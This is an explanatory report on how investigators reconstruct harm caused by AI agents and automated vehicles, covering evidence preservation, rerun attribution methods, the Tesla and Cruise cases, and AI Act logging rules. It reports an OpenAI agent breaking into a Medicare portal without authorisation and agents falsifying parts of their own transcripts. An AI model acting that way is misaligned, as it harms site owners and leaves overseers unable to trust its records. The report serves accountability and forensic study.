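An AI agent is a model that carries out a task through a series of actions, using tools such as a web browser or a database. The result of each action affects the next, so a small early difference can lead to a very different outcome. When an agent causes harm, investigators have to find out which of perhaps hundreds of actions contributed to it before they can ask whether an update was the cause.

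### The Medicare portal breach

Early on 19 June 2026, Canberra time, an OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026) calls it the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and text messages tabled in parliament, the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another health agency, then retrieved public and non-public data from the Medicare portal.

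The government found out almost three months later. The last date in the table comes from Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), and the others come from Information Age.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the breach |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public inbox at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare |
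| 11 September | The agency's security staff see the email |
| 15 September | They confirm that the portal was vulnerable |
| 22 September | The agency first asks OpenAI for details |

OpenAI held the main record of what the agent did, and discovered the breach only by reviewing "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". An agency's own server logs can show which requests arrived, but not what task the agent had or what it had read before sending them.

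OpenAI told Services Australia that its review found no evidence that the model accessed patient-level records or personal information. Smalley and Greig (2026) also report in *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* that the agents did not access individuals' medical records. The agency could check part of this against its server logs, but it depended on OpenAI for information from the agent's side.

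These accounts establish the order of events much better than the cause. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) says the unauthorised access happened during internal training and evaluation, so an update to a public product can't explain it. Information Age adds that the agent lacked the usual safeguards of public models. The missing safeguards are an obvious possible cause, but an agent with them might have done the same thing. To find out, someone would have to give the same model the same task on a copy of the portal, with the safeguards on, and see whether it stopped.

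### What disappears first

Investigators of ordinary computer crime collect the most short-lived evidence first. Dehghantanha and Homayoun, whose three levels of access an earlier section described, propose a similar order for AI systems. The main layers, from the most fleeting to the most durable, are:

| Evidence | How long it lasts |
|---|---|
| Working memory of the chips that run the model | May disappear during the request or just after it |
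| Assembled context, meaning everything the model received at that step | Usually disappears with the request unless someone logs it |
| Tool requests and results in transit | Survive only if someone is capturing them at the time |
| Server logs | Last as long as the operator keeps them, if logging was on |
| Documents that the agent can search | Remain, but change as people edit them |
| Saved traces of the agent's actions, and its long-term memory | Remain if the agent's software records them |
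| Model weights | Stable, but usually only the provider has them |
| Training data and development records | The most stable, and often the hardest for outsiders to reach |

Investigators can rarely recover the first layer, which contains the model's intermediate calculations, because with current tools someone would normally have to set up the recording before the incident. The second layer matters more in practice because it is ordinary text that a developer can save.

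A saved transcript may differ from the text the model received. Suppose a company's purchasing agent pays a fraudulent invoice. The transcript shows a manager's request to pay the month's bills, followed by the payment. But the model also received a system prompt, some saved notes about suppliers and an email containing false bank details. If the log keeps only the first few lines of each tool result, the bank details may be missing, and the agent will seem to have made them up. A complete transcript can also mislead investigators. When a long task no longer fits in the model's context, the agent's software may cut or summarise earlier steps, so the transcript can include a warning that was no longer in the context when the model acted.

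Agents can also tamper with their records. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examined an attack by OpenAI agents on the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. It found that agents had falsified small parts of roughly 7% of the evaluated transcripts, and that some activity was missing from the data. Logs that the agent cannot write to are therefore better evidence.

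### Why a rerun can end differently

Even with the full context, an investigator who reruns the model may get a different answer. One reason is the randomness in how models generate text. Setting the temperature to zero should remove this randomness, but often doesn't.

*Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (Mahale, 2026) cites a test in which Horace He and the company Thinking Machines Lab ran one prompt 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All of them were identical for the first 102 tokens and began to differ at the 103rd. This happened because a server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the number of requests in the batch can affect the order in which the server adds up numbers. Computers round as they go, so the order affects the result. For example, a computer that keeps three significant digits would calculate 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 as 100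 if it added from left to right, because it would round 100.4 down each time. If it added the two small numbers first, it would get 100.8 and round up to 101. When the top two tokens have nearly equal scores, a slight rounding difference can change which one the model outputs. When the researchers used software whose results didn't depend on batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical.

One changed word in an agent's output may change a search query, which brings back a different page and leads to a different action, whereas in a chatbot's reply it often makes little difference. If each step of a 50-step task has a 98% chance of repeating, the whole sequence will repeat only about 36% of the time (0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36).

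The provider may also have replaced the model, or moved it to other chips or newer software, which is enough to change the rounding. The websites an agent visited can change too. Services Australia began to repair its portal within days of reading OpenAI's email, so an agent sent back to it would find a different website. Some steps are unsafe to repeat. For example, rerunning the purchasing agent with its real tools could pay the invoice a second time.

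A single rerun that ends harmlessly is weak evidence that the original harm was a fluke or that someone has fixed the fault. Investigators have to rerun the task many times and compare how often each outcome occurs.

### Which step made the difference?

A natural way to find the decisive step is to go back to a step, let the model choose again, and measure how much the outcome changes on average. Mahale shows with a small constructed example that the result depends on what happens to the later steps.

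Each of the example's four steps produces a 1 or a 0, which can be read as a point for or against a loan application.

1. The agent tosses a coin, and nothing later uses the result.
2. It retrieves a record, which is equally likely to be a 1 or a 0.
3. It tosses another coin that nothing uses.
4. It calls a tool that copies the value from step 2 nine times in ten and reverses it otherwise.

The final score is the average of steps 2 and 4. In the run under investigation, the retrieval returned a 1 and the tool copied it, so the score was 1. By design, the retrieval determines the score, and steps 1 and 3 have no effect on it.

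Suppose the investigator goes back to step 1, tosses the coin again and reruns every later step. The retrieval is now a 1 only half the time, so the average score falls from 1 to 0.5. This fall comes entirely from the new retrieval, but it makes the coin at step 1 appear to have mattered a great deal. Redrawing the retrieval itself gives the same fall.

Alternatively, the investigator can redraw one step and reuse the random numbers from the real run for all later steps. If the investigator repeats the toss at step 1, the retrieval still gives a 1, the tool copies it, and the score stays at 1.

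| Step | Average change in score, later steps run afresh | Average change in score, original randomness held fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Unused coin | −0.50 | 0 |
| 2. Retrieval | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| 3. Unused coin | −0.05 | 0 |
| 4. Tool call | −0.05 | −0.05 |

When reruns use fresh randomness, the useless coin flip at step 1 ties with the decisive retrieval, and the coin flip at step 3 ties with the tool call. Mahale proves that both ties occur on every possible run of this example, so more reruns would not break them. Holding the randomness fixed distinguishes the steps in each pair here.

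But a zero under the second method doesn't prove that a step was harmless. In one run in ten, the tool reverses the retrieved value. If the retrieval gave a 1 in such a run, the tool gave a 0 and the score was 0.5. When the investigator changes the retrieval to a 0 and keeps the original randomness, the tool gives a 1, so the score is still 0.5. The retrieval's direct effect on the score and its effect through the tool cancel exactly. Running the later steps afresh doesn't help, because the average score is then also 0.5.

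The investigator can uncover the retrieval's influence by also holding the tool's output fixed. With that output at 0, changing the retrieval from 1 to 0 lowers the score from 0.5 to 0. But this method can create a sequence of events that the system would rarely produce. If the tool copied a 1 in an ordinary run, holding its output at 1 while changing the retrieval to 0 creates a combination that would occur only one time in ten.

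A step can also score zero, however important it was, because the model gives the same answer every time it reaches that point. Rerunning the step then changes nothing, so investigators have to force a different answer and see what follows.

Sound methods can lead investigators to different steps because they are designed for different questions. Mahale compared this approach with Jaineet Shah's rule, which selects the last step at which the outcome could still have changed. In 60 runs of the example, Shah's rule selected the tool call every time, while the retrieval had the largest effect in 52 of them when randomness was held fixed. For the fraudulent invoice, Shah's rule might select the payment command, which would be relevant to a court deciding whether a safeguard should have blocked the payment. The step with the largest effect might be the false email, which would help a court understand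 why the agent chose that account.

### What this means for logs

To hold the randomness fixed, investigators need a record of it, which an ordinary transcript doesn't contain. Mahale proposes that the system derive each random number from a saved key that depends only on the run, the step and the repetition. If the numbers instead come from one continuous sequence, a rerun that uses one extra number shifts all the later ones. The investigator then unknowingly runs the later steps with different randomness, and a useless step may look decisive. Mahale says these keys add no overhead if developers design them in from the start, but that nobody can add them after an incident.

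Keys alone may not be enough for a language model. The model in effect divides a line into segments, one for each possible token, with each segment's length set by the token's probability. The random number then picks a point on the line. If a change to the context lengthens an early segment, the later ones shift, so the same point may land on a different token. In simulations where two contexts differed in 18% of their probability, reusing the random number gave the same token up to 63% of the time with a vocabulary of 32 tokens, but as little as 0.4% of the time with 100,000. A better way to match the two runs gave the same token 82% of the time regardless of vocabulary size, but it needs the probabilities of all the candidate tokens at each step. Saving these probabilities takes more resources than any of Mahale's other proposals. Without them, an investigator can still estimate a step's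 influence, but less precisely.

These results come from a single-author preprint about a constructed example, and Mahale has not tested the methods on a language model or a deployed agent. The exact cancellation requires the two effects to be equally strong, and it disappeared at the other five weightings Mahale tested. Nobody knows how often something similar happens in real systems. Still, the example shows that investigators can have a complete log of actions and be unable to tell from it which action mattered.

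### Testing a suspected model update

Showing that an update caused the harm is in one way easier than finding the decisive step, because the investigator doesn't need to reproduce the original run exactly. As with a chatbot's replies, the investigator only needs to run the same recorded context many times on the old and new snapshots and count the harmful outcomes from each. For the purchasing agent, that context has to include the saved notes and tool results from just before the payment. Both snapshots need the same settings and serving software, and a dummy payment tool that records each attempt to pay the false account without moving any money.

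Suppose the old snapshot tries to pay in 4 of 200 runs and the new one in 30 of 200. Chance would produce a gap this large in far fewer than one in 100,000 comparisons. The new snapshot's rate is 7.5 times the old one's, so if the new snapshot makes a payment from this point, the probability that the update was responsible is at least 1 − 4/30, or 0.87. If the investigator ran each snapshot only once, there would be an 83% chance that neither tried to pay, and the investigator might wrongly clear the update.

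The investigator should also run two sets of 200 runs on the same snapshot to see how much the counts differ when nothing has changed. Mahale argues that a difference smaller than this background variation should not count as an effect. Even if the old snapshot never tries to pay in 200 runs, its true rate could be as high as about 1.5%.

Starting just before the payment makes a rare harm easier to study, but it misses anything the update changed earlier in the task. For example, the new snapshot might open the fraudulent email in 40% of complete runs and the old one in only 10%. If opening it always leads to the same situation, the new snapshot would try to pay in 6% of complete runs (0.40 × 0.15) and the old one in 0.2% (0.10 × 0.02). The rate ratio would be 30 instead of 7.5. Complete runs measure the update's whole effect, but they require a realistic copy of everything the agent can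 reach, and thousands of repetitions if the harm is rare.

If the update changed both the weights and the system prompt, investigators can test all four combinations of old and new to see whether one change was responsible or only the two together.

Outsiders usually have neither the old snapshot nor the full context. The Decoder reports that METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, wants independent investigators of such incidents to be able to run every model involved, reproduce the behaviour in similar situations and read complete transcripts.

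## How do investigators get evidence the developer holds?

To replay a crash on old software or rerun an old chatbot, an investigator needs files that the developer usually holds. Outsiders have four main ways to get them.

| Route | Who can use it | How long it takes | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory information request | A regulator such as NHTSA | Weeks per letter, often years per investigation | Anything the regulator didn't ask about |
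| Party status in an accident investigation | Organisations the NTSB invites | Often one to two years | Crashes the NTSB doesn't investigate |
| Discovery in a lawsuit | Someone who has sued | Often years | Records the developer says it can't find |
| Data-access request | The person the data describe, under UK or EU law | One to three months | The model itself and other people's data |

US law lets the regulator NHTSA inspect records and require anyone to file reports or answer specific questions, without waiting for a lawsuit or a cooperative company. NHTSA's *Consent Order* with the robotaxi company Cruise explains that each day a company refuses is a separate violation. But the company writes the answers, and the public may never see them. Freedom-of-information requests, such as the one about Autosteer that took 641 days, can obtain only records that an agency already holds.

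The NTSB invites organisations whose products, staff or expertise are relevant to a crash to join its investigation as parties. These parties supply engineers and see the evidence as it comes in, so a carmaker can help interpret its own log. An injured cyclist can't join, because the board's rules exclude lawyers and anyone representing claimants or insurers.

Discovery is the exchange of evidence before a trial. In American federal courts, each side normally has 30 days to answer a request for documents, but disputes over the answers can last years. The families suing OpenAI, including the Raines, can use discovery. Data-access requests are faster and don't require a lawsuit, but the company may supply the data in a form that is hard to use, as Uber's drivers found.

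### The file Tesla couldn't find

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S on Autopilot near Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and looked away from the road. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, who was standing beside the Tahoe, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

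According to Electrek, within about three minutes the car had packed its sensor video, event recorder data and other records into one file, called a collision snapshot, and sent it to Tesla. The car then "unlinked" its own copy. Unlinking removes a file from the computer's index, but the contents usually stay in memory until something overwrites them.

Thadani and Siddiqui describe the search for this file in *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash*. About two months after the crash, a Florida Highway Patrol investigator, David Riso, took two of the car's computers to a Tesla service centre. A technician copied some data and told Riso it was corrupted. The technician later swore that he had never switched on the Autopilot computer, which held the file. Tesla withdrew this testimony after finding evidence that the computer had transmitted data during the visit. Switching it on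 could have started a software update and overwritten the file.

The missing file also affected federal agencies. Riso testified that he would have told the NTSB and the Department of Transportation about the data, according to CleanTechnica's *Tesla Autopilot Crash Trial*.

In 2024 the plaintiffs' lawyers recovered the computers from the Highway Patrol and brought in a hacker known as greentheonly, who had spent years studying Tesla hardware. Tesla suggested switching on the Autopilot computer to see what it contained. He objected, and the two sides eventually agreed on terms for him to examine the data himself. That October, five and a half years after the crash, he searched a forensic copy of the computer's memory. Within minutes he found the key data and a record that Tesla had received the snapshot.

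### What the snapshot showed

The recovered data showed that the car detected a vehicle about 170 feet ahead and a pedestrian at about 116 feet, yet planned a path straight through the Tahoe. It also correctly recognised that it was leaving the drivable road, but did not alert the driver or brake, according to Marquette University Law School's *Yet Another Fatal “Autopilot” Crash* (2026).

At 62 mph, a car covers 170 feet in about 1.9 seconds and needs roughly 160 feet to stop under hard braking, so full braking at the first detection might have narrowly avoided the crash. If the car had started braking only when it detected the pedestrian, it would still have hit them at about 33 mph.

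Tesla argued that the video showed McGee would have had plenty of time to react if he had been watching the road, while the plaintiffs argued that it showed the system failing to warn him. Both arguments can be right. In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible and ordered it to pay $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages.

The plaintiffs blamed Autopilot's design, including Tesla's decision to let it operate on a road it wasn't designed for. They did not have to show that a particular update caused the crash.

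Tesla's lawyer, Joel Smith, said the company had been "clumsy" with the data but had not hidden it. He told the jury, "We didn't think we had it, and we found out we did." But a member of the Autopilot team testified that someone at Tesla had probably taken "affirmative action to delete" the copy on the company's database. Judge Beth Bloom found insufficient evidence that Tesla had intentionally failed to produce the data, but she ordered the company to reimburse the plaintiffs for the cost of retrieving it.

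In February 2026, Bloom refused to overturn the verdict (Insurance Journal, *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, 2026). Tesla has appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which supports Tesla, lists the case as pending. Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the court in July to reverse the verdict or at least cap punitive damages at three times the compensatory award, according to Electrek. The cap would reduce punitive damages from $200 million to about $130 million.

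Other injured people may not be able to recover data this way. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, says in Insurance Journal's *Digging Into Tesla’s Liability in Crash Case* (2025) that a memory card in the car's main computer can hold data going back to the day of purchase, but that the data is in a proprietary format and painful to extract. The hacker told Thadani and Siddiqui that Tesla has since tightened access and that he couldn't extract the data after a similar crash today.

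### What Cruise told regulators

Cruise, a robotaxi company owned mostly by General Motors, had its crash video within hours. Its failure was in what it told regulators.

On 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car ran her over and stopped for less than a tenth of a second. It then pulled forward about 20 feet with her trapped underneath.

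Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to review its dealings with regulators, and the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical cause. Cruise (2024) later released both reports. Quinn Emanuel found that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company briefed officials on 3 October. Staff planned to play a 45-second video and let it "speak for itself", so they did not mention the dragging aloud. In three of the meetings, a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing the whole video clearly.

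NHTSA received a copy of the full video that day, but Cruise left the dragging out of its written reports of 3 and 11 October. It first described the dragging in a report to the agency on 3 November. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) said it had learned of the dragging from another agency, and Quinn Emanuel's forensic review couldn't establish which video Cruise had shown the DMV. An official at the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates paid robotaxi rides, sent Cruise a formal data request on 5 October and on 19 October received a video showing the car's second movement.

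### What the logs established about the software

Exponent traced the dragging to two errors. First, the software misclassified a frontal collision as a side impact, because just before the collision the lidar (laser sensors) had a clear view only of the pedestrian's raised leg. A frontal impact would have triggered an emergency stop, but after a side impact the car was programmed to pull over into the outermost lane. Second, an error in the car's map kept it from detecting that it was already in that lane. Correcting either error would probably have kept the car where it was, so both pass the but-for test.

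Investigators also used the log to rule out a plausible cause of the dragging. The software had repeatedly failed to classify the woman as a pedestrian, but this didn't contribute to the dragging because, after a collision, the software treated every object that wasn't a vehicle as if it were a pedestrian.

It is less clear whether the car could have avoided hitting her in the first place. She landed in its lane 0.78 seconds before impact, and Exponent calculated that the car would have had to request braking by then to avoid her. It requested braking 0.25 seconds before impact. Koopman (2024) concludes in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that the car had enough time to stop, but that is true only if it reacted the instant she landed or anticipated that she might enter its lane.

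The other car struck her 2.9 seconds before the Cruise car did, so the Cruise software could in principle have anticipated the second collision. Exponent nevertheless says that this collision "may not have been avoidable" even if the software had reacted to the first one, which is hard to reconcile with Exponent's own braking calculation. Exponent also compared the car with a reasonable human driver, who probably could not have stopped in time, whereas Koopman asks what an automated system could have done with the data it had.

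Exponent relied on information from Cruise and said it could not guarantee that the information was complete. The public copy of its report redacts the car's software version, and its published conclusions don't compare that version with an earlier one, so outsiders can't tell whether a recent update introduced the fault. Smith (2024) points out that Quinn Emanuel's clients included General Motors as well as Cruise, and that the firm's report doesn't cover General Motors' internal discussions. California regulators rejected calls for an independent investigation, according to SFist (2024).

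### The penalties

The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October 2023. The company then halted its driverless service nationwide and recalled all 950 of its cars for a software update, as Newsday reports. The fines came later:

| Authority | Date | Fine | Other terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| California Public Utilities Commission | June 2024 | $112,500 | Collision reports to the commission |
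| NHTSA | September 2024 | $1.5 million | Reports every 90 days, including on material software updates |
| Federal prosecutors | November 2024 | $500,000 | Three-year deferred prosecution agreement |

California fined Cruise the maximum, $7,500 for each of the 15 days it withheld information, according to Claims Journal (2024). The three fines total about $2.1 million, compared with the $8 million that SFist says Cruise paid the pedestrian in a settlement. Losing the permit was probably a much stronger deterrent.

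A commissioned review can be detailed and still be too generous to the company that paid for it. Quinn Emanuel's review for Cruise concluded that the evidence did not establish an intent to mislead regulators. Ten months later, Cruise signed an agreement accepting responsibility for providing a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence NHTSA's investigation (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*).

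### When the evidence is gone

Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure lets American federal courts penalise a party that loses electronic evidence. The party must have had a duty to keep the evidence because it faced or should have expected a lawsuit, and must have failed to take reasonable steps to do so. The evidence must also be impossible to restore or replace. If the loss harms the other side, the judge can order measures to repair that harm. The judge can tell jurors to presume that the evidence was unfavourable to the party that lost it, or decide the whole case against that party, only if the party intended to deprive its opponent of the evidence.

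A developer that routinely deletes an old model before anyone has complained may face no penalty, even if that model was the only way to test a later claim.

Courts can also punish a party that withholds evidence. In another Florida case, a family suing Tesla over the death of a 19-year-old has asked for case-ending sanctions, alleging that the company repeatedly refused to hand over records of underbody impact tests (Law360's *Tesla Faces Case-Ending Sanctions In Fla. Fatal Crash Suit*).

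### Europe's presumptions

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), can help a claimant who has no proof that the developer acted deliberately. It counts software as a product and covers products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026 (a correction in May moved the date forward by one day). An update sent in 2027 to a car sold in 2025 may still fall under the old rules.

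A claimant must first present enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible. The court must then require the defendant to disclose the relevant evidence it holds, as far as is necessary and proportionate. The court can also order the defendant to present the evidence in an understandable form, which would help a claimant who receives a proprietary crash file.

The claimant still has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but the court presumes some of this in certain circumstances:

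| What the court presumes | Conditions |
|---|---|
| The product was defective | The defendant fails to disclose the required evidence, or the product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent such harm, or an obvious malfunction in normal use caused the damage |
| The defect caused the damage | The claimant has established the defect, and the damage is of a kind typically consistent with it |
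| Either or both | Despite disclosure, proof is excessively difficult, for example because of technical complexity, and the claimant shows that a defect or a causal link is likely |

The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions. But if a manufacturer's own software update made a product defective, the manufacturer can't escape liability by proving that the product was safe when sold.

Suppose the invented carmaker refuses to disclose the log from the cyclist's collision. The court would presume that the car was defective, and might then presume that the defect caused the injury. The cyclist could win compensation without anyone finding out whether Monday's update caused the collision.

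The law firm CMS warns that these rules will make a defendant help the claimant prove the case, sometimes against its own interest, and that the threat of a presumption may push companies towards massive disclosure. A European Parliament summary reflects the opposing argument that injured people need access to the manufacturer's evidence to prove their claims. Mondaq explains that courts can protect trade secrets by restricting access to documents, limiting who attends hearings or allowing redactions. These measures address secrecy better than cost, since a small developer could still spend a great deal finding and explaining the relevant records.

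The disclosure duty also covers only evidence the defendant has. If the carmaker never recorded which software each car was running, a court can't make it disclose that information.

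## What records does the law now require?

The law partly determines whether a developer has anything to disclose, because it can require the developer to record and keep information. The most detailed such law is the European Union's AI Act, but its logging rules do not apply until December 2027, and even then they will not cover most chatbots.

The Act's heaviest duties apply only to high-risk AI systems. Annex III lists uses that count as high-risk, such as screening job applicants, scoring credit and triaging emergency patients. Annex I lists regulated products, such as medical devices, in which AI can serve as a safety component. A general chatbot is not high-risk unless its provider (the company that puts it on the market) intends it for one of these purposes. Under the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), very little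 of the Act applies directly to the part of Annex I that includes cars. Crash investigators therefore still depend on the separate rules for vehicle recorders.

### Logs and how long they last

*Article 12*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires that high-risk systems be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people spot risks and substantial modifications, and help the provider and the deployer (the organisation that uses the system) monitor the system after release. The Act lists minimum log contents only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. These systems must log the time of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who checked the result.

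For every other listed use, the provider largely decides what to log. Mahale points out that a log can serve all the purposes in Article 12 and still not show which retrieval, tool call or model step decided a contested case. The Act's definition of a substantial modification leaves out many AI changes. It covers only changes that the provider did not foresee in its original conformity assessment (the check that a system meets the rules) and that affect compliance or alter the system's purpose. If a provider planned monthly retraining in that assessment, each new version may not count as a substantial modification.

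Providers must keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months, according to activeMind.legal's *Article 19*. Article 26(6) sets the same minimum for deployers. Data-protection law can override this period, and both duties cover only logs under the company's control. If a hospital uses a triage chatbot that a software firm built on another company's model, the hospital may hold the conversations, the software firm the system prompt, and the model's developer the records of its own filters. Each could keep everything it controls and still be unable to reconstruct a reply. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) describes a related problem in hiring, where a firm that builds on someone else's model may struggle to get the technical information it needs to show that it complies with the Act.

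Providers have to keep technical documentation for much longer, ten years, and it must state the system's version and how that version relates to earlier ones. Five years after an injury, an investigator could therefore learn how the provider designed the system but perhaps not what the system told a particular patient. Article 21 lets a public authority demand the logs if it gives its reasons, but doesn't give the injured person that right.

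### The postponement and the grace period

Under the original Act, these duties would have applied from 2 August 2026. In July 2026 the EU postponed them because standards and national authorities were not ready. The amending regulation, available on the EU's law portal EUR-Lex, applies them from 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I.

Systems already on the market when the Act's high-risk duties begin are also exempt unless their design later changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. If the provider of a 2026 system makes a significant change in March 2028, the duties start with the new version, so an investigator may have no logs of the old version for comparison. If the change is not significant, the provider may not have to log either version.

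### Incident reports and explanations

Article 73 requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents, which include a death or serious harm to someone's health. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* gives the time limits, counted from when the provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident:

- 2 days for a widespread infringement or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
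- 10 days for a death
- 15 days for other serious incidents

In most cases, the provider must report sooner if it establishes that the system probably caused the harm. After a death, it must report as soon as it suspects that the system was the cause.

The provider then has to investigate. Until it has informed the authorities, it must not alter the system as part of that investigation in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This rule comes closer than any other in the Act to protecting an old snapshot. However, the provider only has to inform the authorities, not get their permission, and a routine update sent out for other reasons may not count as part of an investigation. The article also doesn't require the provider to have kept any particular record before the incident, so a provider could have to investigate the cause after lawfully deleting the evidence.

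Article 73 required the Commission to issue guidance on these reports by 2 August 2025. That November it was still consulting on a draft and a reporting template, which can be downloaded from the European Commission's *AI Act Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template*. In *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents*, Latham & Watkins expected the final version to apply from August 2026, but the Commission does not appear to have published one by early December.

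Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when a deployer relies on a system listed in Annex III to make a decision that significantly affects them. The deployer must explain what role the system played and the main elements of the decision. On Mahale's reading, the right does not cover how the system produced its output. A rejected loan applicant might learn that a low credit score was decisive, but not that an update the week before had lowered the score.

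Articles 73 and 86 formally began to apply on 2 August 2026, and Mahale treats both as in force, but that may overstate their effect. Both concern high-risk systems, and the July amendment also postponed the rules that define which systems are high-risk. A provider could argue that neither article covers anything until December 2027, and that its existing systems remain exempt after that. Even if Mahale is right, the duty to investigate began sixteen months before the duty to keep the logs an investigator would need.

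### What the draft logging standard would add

Article 12 specifies little about what logs must contain, so the details depend largely on a planned European standard, prEN 18229-1. The Commission's request for that standard didn't specify the contents either. According to Mahale, the Commission only told the standards bodies to cover all the elements of Article 12.

CEN's draft standard *prEN 18229-1* goes further. It defines traceability under Article 12 as being able to reconstruct enough from the logs to verify that a system was operating "in conformity with the version placed on the market". A log that meets this definition should help show which version was running. Where a hazard can cause irreversible harm, the draft would also make providers keep logs until someone can identify the harm and attribute it. This would be much better than keeping logs for six months if nobody links a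 permanent injury to the AI system for a year.

The draft relies on an international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, for much of its technical detail. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by the German engineering association, lists the log contents set out in a draft of that standard, including timestamps, component identifiers and details of errors. These would help an investigator identify which part of a system failed. But a chatbot can give harmful advice without producing an error message, so logs that focus on errors could omit the harmful conversation.

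*Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) noted that neither standard was final in June 2026. Public consultation on the European draft ended on 20 August, and CEN, the European standards body, plans to publish the standard on 30 May 2027, six months before the first logging duties begin. CEN may skip the usual final vote. *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (CEN-CENELEC, 2025) explains that if the consultation result is positive, comments can wait for the next version.

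The date could easily slip. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one of the requested standards, on quality management, by October 2026. Providers don't have to follow a standard, but they have an incentive to, because a system that conforms to a standard cited in the EU's Official Journal is presumed to meet the corresponding requirements.

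### General-purpose models

A separate chapter of the Act covers general-purpose models, the kind behind most chatbots. If a model is capable enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk, its provider must "keep track of, document and report" serious incidents (Article 55, quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). This duty has applied since August 2025, and the Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce it a year later.

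Most of the detail is in the EU's Code of Practice, which companies can choose to sign. Under Commitment 9, signatories agree to report the chain of events behind a serious incident and to analyse its root cause, including the model's outputs, the inputs that led to them and any safeguards that failed. In November 2025 the Commission published a form for these reports (Digital Policy Alert, *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents*, 2025).

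The Code also says signatories should keep information about an incident for at least five years, and a model's documentation, including earlier versions, for ten years after the model's release. But the five-year rule covers only the information that a company gathers about an incident it has recognised. If nobody complains until the chat log is gone, there may be nothing to gather. The ten-year rule covers a description of each model but doesn't require companies to keep a working copy that investigators could test.

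The July amendment also lets the AI Office order a company to retain all the data and documents the Office considers necessary to check compliance. Subject to some exceptions, the power covers AI systems whose provider, or another company in the same group, also developed the underlying model, so it could apply to ChatGPT. It also covers AI built into very large online platforms. Such an order could save a snapshot that a company was about to delete, but not one already deleted.

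*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about recent safety incidents, including how many had occurred and how the companies had changed their safety practices. The companies could answer these questions without preserving the evidence from any particular incident.

### California, New York and Illinois

Three American states regulate the developers of the most advanced models, and their laws are mainly about disasters. Sidhu and colleagues quote the definition of a "critical safety incident" in California's SB 53. It covers unauthorised access to a model's weights that results in death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, and loss of control of a model that causes death or injury. It also covers a model that deceives its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Harm to a user after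 bad advice from a chatbot would probably not qualify. Under EU law, by contrast, a single death can be a serious incident.

California gives developers 15 days to report, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act uses the same definition but allows 72 hours. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

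A duty to report an incident to a government doesn't require anyone to preserve evidence of its cause. SB 53's retention rule covers safety documents, and requires a developer that redacts a published document to keep the full text for five years. The law also requires a developer to publish a report when it releases a new frontier model or substantially modifies an existing one. These reports can help an investigator date a major release, but probably not an edit to a system prompt.

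Illinois's SB 315 became law in July 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. An auditor might see internal version records that an injured person can't get. But none of the three laws appears to require developers to keep users' conversations or retired snapshots.

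### An update in March, an injury in April, a complaint in December

Suppose the hospital's triage chatbot goes on sale in January 2028, so the AI Act's logging rules apply from the start. The software firm updates it on 1 March. On 10 April the chatbot tells a patient with chest pain to wait at home, and the patient suffers permanent heart damage. The family suspects the chatbot only after seeing the advice on the patient's phone, and complains on 10 December.

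If the firm and the hospital keep logs only for the six-month minimum, they will delete the last logs of the old version by the end of August and the record of the April conversation on 10 October, two months too early. If someone had reported the injury in April, Article 73 would have required an investigation while both sets of logs still existed.

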